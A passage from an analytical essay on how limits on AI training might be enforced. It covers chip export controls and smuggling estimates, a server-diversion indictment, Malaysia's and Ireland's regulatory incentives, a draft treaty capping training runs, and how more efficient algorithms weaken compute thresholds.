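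The NAACP, a private group, sued on behalf of people who live near the plant and continued its case after both governments had sided with the company. It wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits. Unlike the Ohio detectives who earned a share of each fine, it has little reason to let a profitable violation continue.

Lawsuits are slow, however. The number of turbines more than doubled in the first six months of the case, and in early November Brown had still not ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, which could stop the turbines before a trial. In August the company said it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted power plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The replacement could take a year or more. Unless Brown grants the injunction, the company may be able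 to run unpermitted turbines for about two years and remove them before a court reaches a final judgment.

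## Limits on AI training and the officials who would enforce them, 2022–2026

The NAACP could count xAI's gas turbines because they stood outdoors on trailers, but it had no such way to count the AI models the company was training a mile away. To train a model, a company runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts it until it performs well. As with the cryptocurrency mine in Fuzhou, outsiders can see the building and its power supply, and may be able to trace the chips, but they can't see what the computers inside are doing.

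National agencies, chip makers and cloud companies would therefore have to do most of the enforcement of a limit on training, with less help from the sheriffs and town boards that enforced other bans. The United States, China and the European Union have not banned large training runs. The closest existing ban is the American one on sending advanced AI chips to China.

### Counting chips instead of models

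Much of the thinking about such limits comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In it, Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, is easier to control than data or algorithms, which people can copy almost for free. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Governments can measure computing power and deny people access to chips. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced chips, so a government that controls those companies doesn't have to find every buyer.

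Sastry and colleagues discussed an international register of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud companies, and hardware that limits how many chips can work together. They warned that smuggling and more efficient algorithms could undermine these measures.

Later researchers asked how a government might hide a data centre from a treaty's inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggested looking for hidden sites through satellite and infrared images, inspections, and suppliers' records of the many specialised parts a data centre needs besides chips. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for secret rooms, as they do at nuclear plants. But well-guarded or underwater sites would be hard to detect with these methods, as would training spread across many small clusters of chips. In September 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to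 AI Treaty Verification?* examined whether heat, sound or images could reveal a submerged data centre. It described as unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

Inspectors also need the host government's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites, where a government would worry about inspectors learning its secrets. Keeping the two separate may already be difficult, since the US Justice Department has called xAI's data centre a matter of national security.

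### How many chips reach China

The United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The 90 per cent confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips.

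Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips alleged to be missing in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It lowered that total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by each one's likely sales. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

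The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of it is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose investigators know of 200,000 smuggled chips. The true total is 250,000 if they detect 80 per cent of smuggling, but 2 million if they detect 10 per cent.

Two alleged schemes also account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in known cases. One involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies sending chips to China. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing chips turn up in South-East Asia, the known total will fall by more than a third.

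Even so, the ban may have achieved a good deal. The smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, which implies that China had about 9 per cent in all. That is a small share for such a large technology industry, though nobody knows what it would have been without the ban.

American officials get no help from local enforcers in China, because selling these chips is legal there. In late 2025 a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency lent 90 million yuan to a firm whose loan documents described a server with banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

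### Sellers who check their own customers

BIS has few enforcement staff. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress that they were "spread too thin". He wanted to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, and its officials overseas from 25 to 65. Kessler was asking for money, so he had reason to stress the shortage. But the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* had also found that a single export-control officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

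BIS therefore relies on manufacturers to check their own customers, although a manufacturer that asks too many questions may lose a sale. The largest prosecution so far shows how such checks can fail. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment of three men linked to an American server maker, widely believed to be Super Micro. The indictment was made public in March 2026. One of the men, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company.

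Prosecutors allege that the men used a company in South-East Asia to buy $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went there within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers, so the men allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working copies. They allegedly used some of these later to fool a Commerce Department inspector, using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels while a security camera recorded them. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The charges against Liaw and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, remain allegations.

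If the indictment is right, senior salesmen profited from deceiving their own company's compliance team, which was honest but easy to deceive. None of the accused is a public official.

Nvidia faces a similar conflict of interest, because it earns money from customers it is supposed to check. Megaspeed became an approved Nvidia partner within four days of being founded, and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. This does not show that Nvidia knew of any smuggling.

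The American government now has a financial interest in chip sales too. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. That revenue gives the government a reason to stop smugglers, who compete with legal sales, but also a reason to allow more sales.

### What Malaysia gains

Malaysia benefits from the chips in two ways. Some pass through its main airport on the way to other countries, while others stay in Malaysian data centres, which rent them out. Renting them out is worth far more to the country. Data centres' share of approved investment rose from 0.4 per cent in 2021 to 43.9 per cent, or 95.8 billion ringgit, in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half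 of the data centres' capacity serves Chinese customers.

But Malaysia could survive a fall in this business. In the worst case that the bank CIMB considered, American restrictions would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Approved investment overstates what the country earns, probably because much of the money buys imported equipment.

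In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his government to track every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*). That July Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or send them through the country. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia has no specific law against re-exporting chips, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the permit rule, which customs officers have used.

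On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers declared as electrical components at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* adds that officers had linked at least five cases to the same network and seized chips worth more than 100 million ringgit, or about $24 million. That is less than a twentieth of the value of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in a few weeks.

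The government was slower to investigate a data-centre tenant. On 10 November the investment and trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said it was checking whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia, and that it had not cleared any company of wrongdoing.

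Smuggling through the airport brings Malaysia little money, whereas data-centre tenants pay rent on buildings that local banks have financed. The ministry that checks whether chips leave the country also has to attract investment, so its caution could reflect dependence on lawful business, or it may simply have lacked evidence. Singapore's investigators complained that they, too, had received little help from the United States.

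Many Malaysians also see the controls as another country's policy. An opposition member of parliament asked whether Malaysia would have to join American sanctions against China, its largest trading partner, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

Singapore also earns money from the chip trade, but has prosecuted people over it. The Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a case over 917 servers now involves five people and six companies.

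### A rule for rented chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best American chips could legally rent them in Malaysia. Renting displaced the use of the chips rather than the chips themselves, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on shipments to Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, but took another 16 months to issue a rule. Meanwhile Nvidia lobbied against limits on remote access, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

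The new rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

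Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the limit. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must assume the worst. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also cover chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies.

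The United States can enforce much of this without Malaysian police. It can refuse to supply more chips to a data centre that breaks the rule, and it has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Britain needed warships to put comparable pressure on Brazil over the slave trade. Malaysia's second finance minister said, "We will comply". Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

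These measures work best against companies that need new chips. They came too late for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that Bloomberg traced to a Shanghai data centre. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, had sold it to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 and obtained a written promise that it would not be diverted.

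### Ireland as Europe's enforcer

Ireland has spent years enforcing European law against companies whose taxes it relies on. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all run their European businesses from there. In 2023 Ireland collected €23.8 billion in corporation tax, more than a quarter of its tax revenue, and ten corporate groups, some of them drug makers, paid about half of it. When the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple in 2016, the Irish government challenged the order in court and lost in 2024.

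Under the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cases against it for the whole EU. For most of the large technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Regulators in other countries can object to its draft decisions. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, makes a binding decision.

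| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine after the board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, privacy information, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, use of data for advertising, 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook, transfers of data to the United States, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

These cases are close to a test for capture, because regulators with less at stake considered the same law and evidence and wanted much larger fines. But the board sees only the cases that regulators disagree about, so these cases are not typical. The Irish regulator can also point out that it has imposed more in fines than any other in Europe. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other regulator objected to either draft. It has to defend its decisions in court, which is a reason for caution. The fines go to the Irish treasury, so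 even a selfish government would have some reason to want them.

However, the regulator has resisted supervision. When the board told it to open a new investigation into Facebook's use of data, the regulator sued to have the instruction annulled. The EU's General Court ruled against the regulator in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives Ireland a smaller role. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, while national authorities oversee many other uses of AI. The Act allows large training runs but presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

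The Commission collects no corporation tax from these companies, so it has less to lose than Ireland. But it also wants Europe to attract AI companies, and in February 2025 it announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment.

### A treaty to stop large training runs

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. An international body would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a declared site, where the body could check its use.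 Inspectors could also demand access to suspicious sites.

The limit on clusters is so low because it is meant to make a banned training run take too long to be of much use. An H100 can carry out about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. By the same rough calculation, 750 could do it in 39 days, so the American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies would still allow a run that this treaty would ban.

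The treaty would depend on its members' own officials. Each government would have to find the chips in its territory, make their owners move them to declared sites and let inspectors in. Malaysia would have to ask data centres to give up tenants, and the United States would have to restrict some of its most valuable companies. A country outside the coalition could invite those companies in, much as provinces compete for firms in Cai and Treisman's model. The coalition would try to prevent this by tracking chips from the factory. By the draft's own account, governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

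A halt to data centre construction in one country, as in the Sanders bill, would be simpler to enforce, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

### Promises without a regulator

In September 2026 American AI companies made two sets of promises about their own conduct. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside AI companies to check their safety. Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company.

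The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Embedded evaluators may notice a dangerous training run, but unless a law or contract gives them the power to stop it, they can only report it or resign. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason to please it. Chinese pollution-monitoring firms had a similar reason to please the local governments that hired them.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise about safety might count as deception. But the commission would have to prove the deception, and a company could avoid a case by withdrawing its promise before breaking it. Directors and investors could insist that the company keep the promise, though they usually earn more if it trains a better model sooner.

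### Large sites and small ones

The best reason to expect enforcement of limits on AI training to escape local capture is that the largest runs need so much equipment that few sites can host them. A national agency might have to watch a few dozen sites, compared with the thousands of illegal bars under Prohibition. It could send its own inspectors and compare their findings with chip sales and electricity use, which would make it hard for a county to hide a data centre it wanted to protect.

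This argument assumes that the national government wants to find violations, and the Justice Department's defence of xAI in Southaven suggests that it might not. A president who considered AI essential to national defence could decline to enforce a training limit anywhere in the country. Foreign governments would probably notice, since the sites are conspicuous, but they would need some way to punish him.

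More efficient training could also make the sites smaller. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at the same level and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. They measure each model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and use the formula

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

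where C is the computing power used in training. Each further doubling of C reduces the loss by less. Meanwhile both developers benefit from cheaper chips and from better algorithms, which make a given amount of computing 2.8 times as effective each year. With these figures, the richer developer's lead peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply to newer methods, in which an AI system learns by trial and error or from data it has produced. With an older estimate of how computing power affects loss, the peak comes later, at about ten years. A small difference in loss could still matter a great deal if it separates a model that can do something dangerous from one that can't.

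But a fixed limit on operations becomes weaker if algorithms improve at roughly this rate. After three years, developers would need only about 1/22 as much computing to train an equally capable model. A model that once took 10^24 operations to train could then be trained on 16 H100s in about 12 weeks. The institute's draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. Enforcers would have to monitor researchers as well as chips, although algorithms might improve more slowly anyway if companies could no longer run large experiments.

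Sixteen H100 chips use about 20 kilowatts and would fit in a back room. Satellites would not find them, and national inspectors could hardly visit every building that uses that much power. If small clusters became dangerous, governments would need landlords, electricity companies and local police to find them, including in towns where a cluster's owner was an important employer.
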